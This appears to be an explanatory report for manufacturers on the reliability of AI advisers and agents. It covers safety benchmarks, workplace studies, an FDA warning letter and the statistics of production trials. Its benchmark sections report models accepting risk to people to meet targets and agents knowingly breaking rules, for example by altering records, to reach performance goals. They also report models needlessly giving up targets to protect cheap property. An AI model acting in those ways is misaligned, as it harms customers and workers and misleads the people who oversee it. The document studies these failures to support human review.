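*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) presents scenarios in which a model acts as a manager and chooses between two options. One meets the target but carries some risk of harm to people, and the other is safe but misses the target. In a second set of scenarios, only cheap, replaceable property is at risk, so a model that still chooses to miss the target is being needlessly cautious. The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025.

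| Model | Chose safety when people were at risk | The same, when told that only the goal matters | Met the target when only cheap property was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 13% |

No model did well both at protecting people and at meeting its target when only cheap property was at risk. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always protected people, but in most cases it also gave up the target to protect cheap property. GPT-4o met its targets and accepted the risk to people more often than not. All the models became more careful as the share of people at risk rose from 5 to 15 percent.

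Excessive caution can also hurt a plant. Scrapped parts are cheap and replaceable, and if no defective parts reach customers, a little more scrap can be worth the extra output. An adviser with Sonnet 4's habits might recommend the slower cycle whatever the scrap and output figures were. The supervisor would probably never notice the lost output, because the plant wouldn't have tried the faster cycle.

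It is unclear how far the percentages apply to factories. The researchers generated scenarios for 11 fields, including manufacturing, but the scores in the table pool several fields. Unlike a supervisor's question, many scenarios also gave the model a stake of its own, such as avoiding replacement by a competitor. The model had only two options, while a good adviser could suggest a third, such as a trial run.

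### Targets in longer tasks

An agent with access to a company's files has more ways to meet a target than an adviser choosing between two options, such as changing the records that the target is based on. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used 40 simulated office tasks in which an agent had a performance target, a set of rules and, usually, no honest way to satisfy both. A revised version from 2026 tested 12 models. Four language models judged the agents' actions, and a run counted as a violation if the agent had knowingly broken a rule to reach the target.

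| Model | Runs with a violation | Target ordered | Target only stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 43% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 63% | 69% | 56% |

Nine of the 12 models broke a rule in at least a quarter of their runs. Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but because those runs covered only 40 scenarios, its true rate could be as high as about 9 percent.

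Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the newer model had a lower violation rate in five cases and a higher one in four. The clearest increases were from 6 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 40 percent for Grok 4.1 to 63 percent for Grok 4.20. A plant that has tested one version for this behaviour would have to test the next one as well.

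The rates come from a stress test that put agents in situations they would rarely face in everyday work. Only five of the 40 tasks came from logistics, supply chains or industry, while 19 came from healthcare. No people checked the judges' verdicts, though at least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5 percent of runs. The closest equivalent in a plant would be an agent that prepares the quality report and also has permission to edit the inspection records. Removing that permission is a more dependable safeguard than choosing a model with a low score.

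In both studies, the models mostly recognised the problem when asked about it directly. In *ManagerBench*, their harm ratings for the options were close to people's. In the office tasks, GPT-5.5 later judged 14 of its own 17 violations unethical, and Grok 4.20 did so for 46 of 49. It may therefore help to paste a recommendation into a fresh conversation, without the target, and ask what could go wrong. The office-task figures cover only runs that contained a violation, so they don't show how often such a review would raise a false alarm.

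### When the user wants a particular answer

A supervisor who asks about a 27-second cycle probably hopes the answer is yes. None of these simulations tested how a model answers a factory question when someone has stated a preference for speed, but two tested something similar.

In *ManagerBench*, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to achieve the goal and disregard everything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing safety fell by 55 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 35, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by only 6. An ordinary remark such as "we could really use the extra parts" is much less blunt and would probably have a smaller effect. But the results show that one sentence about priorities can reverse a recommendation when the facts are the same.

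The office tasks used milder language. Each had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only mentioned it. Across all the models, agents broke a rule in 34 percent of tasks when ordered to reach the target and 29 percent when it was only mentioned. Most of the pressure therefore seems to come from having a target at all, so a supervisor may not reduce it much by avoiding pushy language.

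Some changes of wording had no such effect. When Zhao and colleagues described the newsvendor problem in terms of losses instead of profits, the models did not switch from avoiding risk to seeking it, although earlier research on a different problem had led the researchers to expect that they would. It is therefore hard to predict how a preference for speed will affect a model's advice without testing it. A supervisor can ask about the 27-second cycle in three separate conversations, using the same figures for defects and costs, once neutrally, once adding that output is behind, and once adding that a customer has complained about quality. A sound recommendation should be the same in all three, unless the added remark changes the value of an extra part or the cost of an escape.

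The preference can also come from the company rather than the supervisor. Companies often give a chatbot standing instructions that its users never see, and a line such as "help the team maximise output" would apply to every question asked on the shop floor.

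## Use by factory staff, and a drug maker cited by the FDA

Staff in a working plant choose whether to ask a model for advice, whether to check its answer and whether to act on it, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides who receives the advice and what happens next. Most studies of staff choices are small, and many record only what people thought of the tool.

### A chat assistant in a detergent factory

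In *Knowledge Sharing in Manufacturing using Large Language Models*, Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a chat assistant they built for the operators of a detergent factory. When someone asked a question, software searched the factory's manuals and reports of past problems, then added the most relevant passages to the prompt. The prompt also included an instruction not to respond if those passages didn't contain the answer.

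Four managers and five operators tried the assistant. They asked it questions, filled in a report on a recent problem, had the assistant check the report's logic, and uploaded new documents. They liked having information at hand and getting small tasks done faster. They also complained that a question had to be very specific to get a reliable answer, and that people could waste time searching for a solution nobody had recorded. One manager warned that inadequate answers would put safety at risk. An operator found it "faster and easier to ask an expert colleague". That isn't always possible, because one operator runs a line alone on the night shift.

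The company considered it too risky to let operators use the assistant while running the line. The study therefore contains only first impressions from nine people and no data on stoppages, scrap or repair times.

The researchers, half of them at Delft University of Technology, also compared seven models on 20 questions about the factory's documents. An easy question asked for the temperature at which a grease needs renewing, and a hard one asked what to do about an overloaded turntable. These are the scores out of 100 for six of the models:

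| Model | Average length in words | Invented content | Completeness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69 | 0 | 95 | 97.5 |
| StableBeluga2 | 58 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | 128 | 13 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Guanaco 33B | 190 | 65.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The weakest models wrote the longest answers, so length is not a reliable sign of quality for an operator. GPT-4 scored zero for invented content, but with only 20 questions, its true rate could be as high as about 14 percent. One person marked all the answers, which adds some further uncertainty.

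All of these models are now old, and their successors probably read manuals better. But a newer model still can't retrieve a repair that nobody wrote down, so the complaint about missing solutions would remain.

### Robot programmers with and without an agent

Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, followed four programmers at AKE Technologies, which builds robotic production systems, and measured their work as well as their opinions. The programmers had 7 to 14 years' experience with the software they use to program and simulate the robots.

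AKE doesn't allow customers' code to leave the company, so the agent ran on AKE's own server. It combined Claude Code, a program that lets a model read and edit files, with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers had tried several other open models, and this one worked best.

The team lead chose six kinds of task from real projects, such as finding errors in a program or reversing a robot's path. On the first day, each programmer did three tasks with the agent and three without. Eight weeks later, all but one returned to do similar versions of the six tasks, using the agent only for the three they had first done without it.

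| | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time, first day | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Finished in time, second day | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average rating for function, first day | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Average rating for function, second day | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Breaches of AKE's coding standards, first day | 25 in 10 programs | 11 in 10 programs |
| Breaches of AKE's coding standards, second day | 16 in 8 programs | 15 in 7 programs |

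Over both days, the programmers finished 19 percent of the tasks with the agent and 67 percent without it. The ratings used a scale on which 3 meets expectations and 5 is the maximum. They are weaker evidence than the finishing times because the team lead knew which solutions came from the agent.

Much of the trouble came from how people used the agent. They asked it to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the program. As the conversations grew longer, it moved away from correct solutions. Its first answers were often a good start, so programmers might have done better by taking the first draft and making the small corrections by hand.

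The agent did best at generating long, repetitive sets of robot movements, the only kind of task where its results were at least as good as manual work on both days. Even on these tasks, it didn't reliably save time. One programmer took 15 minutes with the agent and 18 without it, but another reached the 45-minute limit with it and took 23 minutes without it.

In the error-finding task, the team lead had planted two syntax errors and six logic errors in each program. On the second day, both programmers who worked alone fixed all the errors, while the most experienced of the four, working with the agent, fixed the syntax errors but none of the logic errors. This result comes from only one person with a 30-minute limit, but logic errors would matter most on a customer's line because a program that contains them can still run.

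The programmers had hardly used the prepared commands on the first day, so for the second day Fares and Herbold gave the agent the robot's reference manual automatically. After this change, five of eight programs made with the agent met all the standards, compared with two of ten before. The programmers still finished no more tasks. The agent had no view of the simulated robot, so it worked from the code with no information about what was in the robot's way.

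The results apply to four people and a model that a company can run on one graphics processor. A leading commercial model might do much better, but a company with confidential data may face the same restriction as AKE.

The programmers' opinions were a poor guide to the results. On the first day, the programmer who used AI most often finished one of three tasks with the agent and all of the other three without it, yet then strongly agreed that the agent sped up development. After the second day, the three remaining programmers rated their wish to use AI at 4.33 out of 5, but their agreement that it improved their results at only 1.67.

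Studies that collect only ratings call for caution. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), for example, three people who work with manufacturing equipment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an assistant's answers to six questions. Their feedback can help improve the assistant, but the study did not measure whether the assistant helped them use a machine better.

For some work, accuracy may matter less than one might think. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports that engineers interviewed at a chip designer raised accuracy less often than the researchers expected. They mostly used the tools to look up things like software commands or to write short pieces of code. One likely explanation is that a wrong command usually fails within seconds, whereas a moulding supervisor who accepts too short a cooling time may not find out until customers complain.

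### What GE Appliances' account can establish

Large manufacturers have gone well beyond small trials. Hsu's NPR report on GE Appliances describes a plant in Georgia where AI-powered cameras monitor the assembly lines. If a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music, such as AC/DC, to bring staff over quickly.

This specialised system recognises mistakes in images. The plant can test it by sending ovens with known faults past the camera and counting how many it misses. A good result would be no evidence that a language model gives sound advice about line speed, because that advice requires weighing costs and consequences, while the camera system only has to detect that a part is wrong. Good results from software that detects an overheating motor or forecasts demand, both of which GE Appliances also describes as AI, would be no evidence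 of this either.

The company's closest equivalent to an adviser is a report that plant managers can now read at the start of the day, which lists likely problems and suggests solutions. Moore (2026), in *GE Appliances Expands Factory AI With 800 Gemini Enterprise Agents*, adds that the company uses Google's Gemini platform to summarise shifts and let staff ask questions about production data in ordinary language. The company says its agents analyse a shift in minutes instead of hours.

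These accounts are good evidence that a major manufacturer uses language models for such work and that its managers value them, but much weaker evidence of the models' effect on performance. Bill Good, the vice president of manufacturing, estimates that each percentage point of improvement in performance saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year, but that estimate applies to improvement from any cause. The company has been collecting factory data for more than a decade, and AI-written reports are only the latest of many changes there.

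The company also credits an agent that communicates with suppliers for a 25 percent reduction in backorders. Without a comparison group, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from the agent rather than from changes in demand or supply.

Good told NPR that stopping one assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute. A report that prevents a one-hour stop would save $18,000 to $30,000, while a wrong diagnosis that adds 20 minutes to a repair would cost $6,000 to $10,000. To calculate the net benefit, the company would need to count the stops prevented, the repairs delayed and the suggestions staff rejected. The company has nine major plants, so it could introduce the reports at some randomly chosen plants first and compare the results with those at the others.

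A person can still reject the advice. In an interview with Assembly Magazine, Good described equipment that diagnoses and adjusts itself while an operator oversees the process and intervenes when necessary. How much protection this gives depends on whether the operator can tell that something is wrong.

Good, who has worked in manufacturing for nearly 40 years, also believes that AI has narrowed the gap between veterans like him and people with five years of experience. "It can outthink me," he told NPR. If he is right, the least experienced staff have the most to gain from an AI adviser, but the best experiment on AI business advice found the opposite.

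### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers randomly gave some owners an adviser based on GPT-4, available on WhatsApp, and gave the rest business guides, which people rarely use. Each answer from the adviser contained three to five practical suggestions.

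The adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit on average. The working paper's main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the true average could be a small loss or a modest gain.

That average combined two different results. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser caused businesses that had been performing below the median to do nearly 10 percent worse, while those above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The difference between the groups was more than 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 in the working paper, so its exact size depends somewhat on the analysis.

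The two groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to change something because of it, but they chose to follow different advice. Weaker performers were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, while stronger performers more often found changes that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

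Random assignment makes the evidence on revenue and profit fairly strong, although the owners reported the figures themselves. The explanation is less secure because it rests on an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. The trial also did not label each suggestion right or wrong, and some suggestions, such as cutting prices, are sometimes good ideas, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people accept bad advice.

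The percentages don't apply to factories. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and 80 percent had never used generative AI. GPT-4 is now an old model. A plant also has engineers, procedures and production data that a car wash lacks, and a manager's mistake may take longer to appear in a large company's profits than in a small shop's takings.

The same mechanism could well apply in factories. "Lower your prices" is advice that is right in general but can be wrong for a particular business, just as a textbook cooling time for a thin part can be wrong for a thick one. An experienced moulding engineer who sees "shorten the cooling time" among five suggestions for a thick housing might skip it and choose a better suggestion. A new supervisor could pick it because it is the simplest to carry out. A plant that measured only the average effect of its adviser could then miss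 the harm on that supervisor's shift.

Some other studies support Good's view that AI helps weaker performers catch up. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment in Alibaba's after-sales service, reports that an AI assistant made service faster and improved its subjective quality. Its effects varied between workers in a way that can narrow performance gaps.

The difference probably comes from the kind of work. A customer-service worker can often send a suggested reply with little change, but a business owner has to decide which problem to tackle and which suggestion fits. A factory has both kinds of task. Summarising the night shift's log is closer to customer service, and deciding whether to run at 27 seconds is closer to running a business. It would be sensible to let inexperienced staff use a model freely for the first kind, but to have someone who knows the process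 review its advice on the second.

The researchers who ran the trial in Kenya suggest a similar safeguard for high-stakes decisions. They also suggest giving the model more information about the user's situation so it can filter out generic advice. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack the expertise to judge the advice. The trial did not test these remedies.

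### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs labeled as relieving shingles and genital herpes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, lists what the inspectors found.

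The owner told the inspectors that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make a product and what to record. The company did not adequately review these documents, and the FDA treated that failure as a violation in itself.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which means collecting evidence, before sale, that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. For a cream, a manufacturer might make several full batches and measure whether the active ingredient is evenly mixed in each. When the inspectors pointed out the requirement, the owner replied that the company had not known about it because the AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA called this overreliance on AI.

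The case needs careful interpretation because Purolea's problems went far beyond its paperwork. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened directly from the production area to the outside. The company released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. It also did not adequately test its ingredients, and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking their accuracy. Staff could have recognized that insects don't belong in a drug plant without consulting a language model or a regulation.

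It is also unclear what the agent did wrong. The public letter doesn't identify the model or include the prompts and answers. The owner may have asked only for documents, and not what else the law required. The agent may have mentioned validation in a document that nobody read closely. The only evidence that it didn't is the owner's statement to inspectors who had just found a violation.

It is also unknown what Purolea would have done without AI. It might have hired a consultant who knew about validation, copied another company's procedures and made the same mistake, or had no written procedures at all. One case is not enough to estimate how often companies misuse AI in this way, because regulators write warning letters about failures and not about plants where the documents were sound.

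The letter documents that when an agent did not mention any further requirements, the company took this as evidence that it had nothing more to do. The same mistake could happen in a much cleaner plant.

### Why a missing step is hard to notice

Reviewers can miss a missing requirement more easily than a wrong number. If an AI-written procedure gives a mixing time of 5 minutes and the recipe specifies 15, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two. But a reviewer could check every sentence in Purolea's procedures, find each one correct and still not discover that the company had to validate its process.

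The reviewer can notice the gap only if they know what a complete set of procedures contains, and people often turn to an adviser because they lack that knowledge. A polished document can hide the gap, since its numbered steps and signature boxes make it look complete. Asking the agent to check its own work may not help if it looks only at what it has written.

Comparing the documents with a list from another source works better. A drug maker could take its list from the regulations and have someone find the procedure and evidence that satisfy each requirement. An empty entry for process validation would then be as easy to notice as a wrong mixing time. A moulding shop could write its own list for any change in machine settings, covering the trial run, the capacity of the next station, the cost of defective parts that reach customers and the name of whoever approved the change.

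Asking a broader question in a new conversation, such as "What must we do before we sell the first batch?", can also help. A model asked only to write a cleaning procedure may not mention validation. It might do so in response to the broader question, but a company that relies on the new answer without consulting the regulations is taking the same risk again.

### What the regulators require

The FDA did not forbid Purolea from using AI. The company had already stopped making drugs when the FDA sent its letter. If it resumes production and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The quality unit is the part of a drug company that approves or rejects things such as procedures, ingredients and finished products.

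The FDA based this requirement on its existing manufacturing rules, which make the company responsible whether a person or a program drafts the document. The FDA sent the letter to one company, but the same rules apply to other drug makers in the United States. The rules don't apply to a shop that moulds plastic clips, although it could adopt the same practice.

Reviewing an agent's documents works only if the reviewer knows the subject independently of the agent. A signature alone would not have solved Purolea's problem, because an owner who had never heard of process validation could have read and approved every page. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation if it resumes production.

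The European Commission proposed a stricter approach in July 2025, when it published a consultation draft of Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft covers AI models that stay fixed while in use and always give the same output for the same input, such as an image classifier that inspects tablets. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified and trained staff must be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

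Writing a drug's specification would probably count as critical under the 2025 draft of Annex 22, since the specification determines which batches a company may sell. Under the FDA's letter, an AI agent could draft it if the quality unit reviewed and cleared the result. The final wording of the annex may differ, so a company that sells medicines in Europe should check the version in force before giving this work to a language model.

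## Testing a recommendation against defect data before acting

A plant can learn the defect rate at an untried speed only by making parts, which can take days. Several quicker checks should come first, because they may show that the recommendation isn't worth a trial.

### Five checks, cheapest first

| Check | Typical time | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the definitions and units | Minutes | A yield that counts reworked parts as good | A cost that nobody mentioned |
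| Recalculate in a spreadsheet or script | Minutes | Wrong arithmetic | Wrong inputs |
| Vary the uncertain inputs | Under an hour | A recommendation that depends on a guess | A constraint left out of the calculation |
| Compare with past defect records | Hours | A process fact that is false for this machine | The effect of a setting the plant has never used |
| Make a trial run | Days | The change in defects on this machine | Rare defects, and ones that appear months later |

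Units deserve as much attention as definitions. Suppose the $200 cost of an escape came from a list of complaints, each covering ten parts. The cost per escaped part would then be $20. The slower cycle is cheaper only when an escape costs more than about $61, so correcting the unit would reverse the recommendation.

For the second check, someone should enter the formula in a spreadsheet instead of asking the same model again, because a consistent model will repeat its mistake. If an agent collected the data, someone should also check the number of records. A defect rate for a shift that made 680 parts should not come from only 410 of them, and the log of tool calls will show which records the agent read.

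In *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), a draft for consultation, the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) warns that AI systems can give different outputs for identical requests. It therefore asks companies to validate the outputs by traceable means, such as defined rules and limits. A plant could, for example, check them against a spreadsheet that contains its approved formula and the permitted range for each machine setting.

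The third check shows which uncertain inputs matter. The table below gives the change in the cost of a good part, in cents, when the moulding cycle falls from 30 seconds to 27. A minus sign means the faster cycle is cheaper. The other figures are the same as before, with 1 percent of parts defective at 30 seconds and inspection missing 10 percent of defective parts.

| Defect rate at 27 seconds | $50 per escape | $200 per escape | $400 per escape |
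|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | −6 | −3 | +1 |
| 1.5% | −4 | +3 | +14 |
| 2.0% | −1 | +14 | +35 |

If the quality manager is sure that an escape costs no more than $50, the faster cycle is cheaper in every row. At $200, which cycle is cheaper depends on the defect rate, so that is the number to measure. The cost formula doesn't include the next station, the clip station, so the table doesn't show that it needs 29 seconds per part.

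### How past records can mislead

A plant that has already used both cycle times may have the defect rates in its database, and a model connected to it could retrieve them in seconds. Suppose the machine makes two products, and the records are as follows:

| Defective parts | 30 seconds | 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Thin covers | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) |
| Thick housings | 270 of 9,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
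| All parts | 275 of 10,000 (2.75%) | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) |

The defect rate was twice as high at the faster cycle for both products, but the totals make it look as if the faster cycle nearly halved it, because operators mostly kept the slow cycle for the thick housings, which warp more easily at any speed. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing the cycles separately for each product exposes the problem. Redoing the arithmetic would not, because a model that reported only the last row would have used every record and calculated correctly. If the plant made equal numbers of the two products at each speed, the rates in the table would give 1.75 percent defective at 30 seconds and 3.5 percent at 27.

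Separating the products corrects only for a difference that the database records. Operators may also shorten the cycle when the machine is running well and lengthen it when parts start to warp, which would make the fast cycle look safer than it is. Few databases record why someone changed a setting, so the supervisor would have to ask the operators.

A change in inspection can also distort the comparison. Suppose the true defect rate stays at 2 percent. If inspectors miss 10 percent of defective parts, the recorded defect rate is 1.8 percent. If a hurried crew misses 30 percent, the recorded rate falls to 1.4 percent. That looks like an improvement, but the share of parts that are defective but pass inspection has tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

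Customer returns take longest to arrive, which makes whatever the plant did most recently look better than it was. For example, 10,000 parts made at 30 seconds each a year ago might have produced ten returns. The same number made at 27 seconds each two months ago might eventually produce 20, but if only a quarter have arrived so far, the count is five. Comparing the returns received within 60 days of shipment for both groups would remove most of this bias.

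Past records can still refute a specific claim. For example, if parts that cooled for 14 seconds came out warped, the claim that 12 seconds is enough is wrong. The records also show the usual defect rate and how much it varies from day to day, which the plant needs to know to plan a trial.

### How many parts a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two defect rates is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

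Here *n* is the number of parts at each setting, and p₁ and p₂ are the two defect rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, so if the rates are equal, the trial still has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

To detect a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent, the plant needs 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 parts at each setting. Making them takes about 17 hours at the 27-second setting and 19 hours at the 30-second setting. Detecting a rise to 1.35 percent, the break-even rate in the earlier cost calculation, takes about 15,000 parts at each setting, or about 112 machine-hours at 27 seconds and 125 at 30. The sample is larger because the gap between the rates is about a third as large, and the required sample size is roughly proportional to the inverse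 square of that gap.

JMP, which makes statistics software, gives an example with two silicon wafer production lines. Its calculator gives a sample size of 2,554 for distinguishing a defect rate of 8 percent from one of 6 percent with the same significance and power, and the formula above gives almost the same number per line. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference between those higher rates therefore takes about as many parts as detecting a one-point difference in the moulding shop.

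A plant that trusts its figure of 1 percent for the 30-second cycle could test only the new setting. *Sample sizes required*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this comparison of a single process with a fixed rate. The corresponding calculation gives about 980 parts at 27 seconds and none at 30. This saves a lot of time, but the comparison depends on the old figure still being accurate. If a new batch of plastic had raised the defect rate at both speeds, the plant would wrongly blame the faster cycle.

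The faster cycle may still produce more defects even if a trial finds no significant difference. Suppose 23 of 2,300 parts are defective with a 30-second cycle and 30 of 2,300 with a 27-second cycle. The rates are 1.0 and 1.3 percent, and the difference is not significant. But the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.9, and a rise of 0.9 points would add about 12 cents to the cost of each good part. The supervisor should check whether the plant could afford the increase at the upper end of this interval.

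### What a short run with few defects can establish

A supervisor in a hurry might make 300 parts at 27 seconds, which takes two and a quarter hours, and count the failures. At the old rate of 1 percent, the expected number is three, so three or fewer would look reassuring. As NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* explains, the number of defective parts in a random sample follows the binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

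| True defect rate | Chance of three or fewer defective parts in 300 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 65% |
| 1.35% | 42% |
| 2% | 15% |

If the faster cycle had doubled the defect rate, about one trial in seven would still look fine. At the break-even rate, the trial would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The usual approximate methods for comparing two rates are also unreliable with so few failures. *2-Sample % Defective Test*, from the statistics software maker Minitab, states that its approximate interval is generally accurate when each sample contains at least five defective parts.

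A run with no defects at all seems more convincing. The rule of three gives the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run:

Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of parts

The rule comes from finding the defect rate *p* at which a run of *n* parts would have no defects only 5 percent of the time. This rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. After 300 parts with no defects, the upper limit is 1 percent, so the result would be good evidence against a rate of 2 percent. But the supervisor can't count on getting that result, because even if the true rate is still 1 percent, only about one run in 20 will have no defects.

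The rule is less reassuring about escapes. If a customer receives 300 parts and reports no problems, the escape rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At $200 per escape, that would add an average of $2 to the cost of each part, more than the plant spends making it. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 parts without a complaint, so a trial is a poor way to learn about rare failures.

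### Measuring parts instead of counting failures

A pass or fail result discards most of the information in a measurement. A part that warps by 0.49 mm and one that warps by 0.20 mm both pass a limit of 0.50 mm, but a small increase in warping would make a batch full of parts like the first fail.

In the earlier warping example, the standard deviation was 0.05 mm. A defect rate of 1 percent then corresponds to average warping of 0.384 mm, and a rate of 2 percent to 0.397 mm. To detect a change in an average, the plant needs:

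n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change in the average)²

| Rise to detect | Parts per setting, counting defects | Parts per setting, measuring warping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 210 |
| 1% to 1.35% | 15,000 | 1,200 |

Measuring the parts therefore shortens the trial at 27 seconds from 17 hours to less than two. It may also give a warning before any part fails, because the average can move towards the limit while every part still passes.

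These savings assume that parts fail because of the measured dimension. Measuring warping, for example, doesn't detect cracks or stray marks. The calculation also assumes that the spread stays the same, but in the polypropylene experiment parts varied more when the cooling time was short. If the standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.06 mm while the average stayed at 0.384, the defect rate would rise from 1 percent to 2.7 percent, so the plant should compare the spread as well as the average.

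Gauge error also matters because the average changes by only 0.014 mm. Random gauge error with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm would raise the number of parts needed by about a third. Plastic keeps shrinking after it leaves the mould, so staff should measure every part after the same delay.

### Running the trial

A sound trial alternates between the two settings in blocks. If the plant ran the 30-second cycle on Monday and the 27-second cycle on Tuesday, defects from a damp batch of plastic on Tuesday could be mistaken for an effect of speed. With two-hour blocks, both settings get a share of each shift and each batch. Tossing a coin to decide which setting comes first in each pair of blocks prevents one setting from always running when the machine is warmer.

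The mould needs time to reach a steady temperature after each change, so the comparison should leave out the first 15 minutes of every block. Each block then supplies 210 usable parts at 30 seconds or 233 at 27. Eleven pairs of blocks, or 44 hours, give about 2,300 parts at the slower setting and 2,600 at the faster one. If defects come in clusters, for example because a cooling channel is partly blocked for an hour, the trial will need more blocks than the formula gives. Comparing the rates block by block will show whether one bad hour produced the whole difference.

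Inspection has to stay the same throughout, with the same limits and gauges and preferably with inspectors who don't know which setting made each part. Slipping in some parts with known defects is also useful because it shows how many the inspectors catch. If they miss 10 percent at both settings, the recorded defect rates will be 0.9 and 1.8 percent instead of 1 and 2, and the number of parts needed will rise from about 2,300 to 2,600.

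The plant should hold the trial parts until it has the results. If 2 percent of 2,600 parts from the faster cycle were defective and inspection missed a tenth of those, shipping the parts would send about five defective ones to customers, at a cost of roughly $1,000. Holding all the trial parts allows a second inspection if the trial goes badly.

Before starting, the supervisor should write down how many parts to make and what result would justify the change. Otherwise, the supervisor may be tempted to check the numbers after every block and stop when they are favourable. If there is no real difference, testing at 5 percent significance after each of ten equal stages gives about a 19 percent chance of a "significant" result at some stage. Sequential tests allow early stopping, but they use stricter limits for each look, set in advance.

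A separate rule can stop the trial if the new setting is clearly harmful. For example, the plant could return to 30 seconds if ten or more parts in any block of 233 are defective. At a defect rate of 1 percent, this would happen by chance in fewer than one block in 5,000.

### What drug makers and car-part suppliers have to show

Drug makers have long had to plan their tests in this way. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) calls for a written protocol that specifies the manufacturing conditions, the data to collect, the number of samples and the criteria for success. The usual staff should make the test batches under normal conditions, and the manufacturer should sample more extensively than in routine production. It should not exclude a result without a documented scientific reason. The manufacturer has to complete the study successfully before selling the product, with exceptions that the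 FDA expects to be rare.

Before changing a machine's set-point later, a drug maker must also describe and justify the change, plan it and get the quality unit's approval. The company must take these steps even if its AI adviser never mentions them, as Purolea's owner said its adviser never mentioned process validation. Most of the guidance's advice about protocols would also suit a moulding shop.

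Europe's rules on using language models for such work are less settled. In February, the EU's medicines agency (EMA, 2026) reported that the consultation on the draft Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected the final text by the end of the year. In August, Drapeau (2026) argued in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the proposed ban on generative AI in critical applications might not survive.

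In the car industry, a supplier may need permission to change the cycle. Many carmakers and large suppliers use the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP) of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body. According to ANSI's *AIAG*, a catalogue of the group's manuals, PPAP is meant partly to determine whether a process can consistently meet the requirements in an actual production run at the quoted rate. The *Supplier PPAP Handbook* (2018) of Prestolite, an electrical-parts maker, lists a change in the production process among the possible reasons for a new approval. It also requires suppliers to get permission before they start any change that affects the part or the process.

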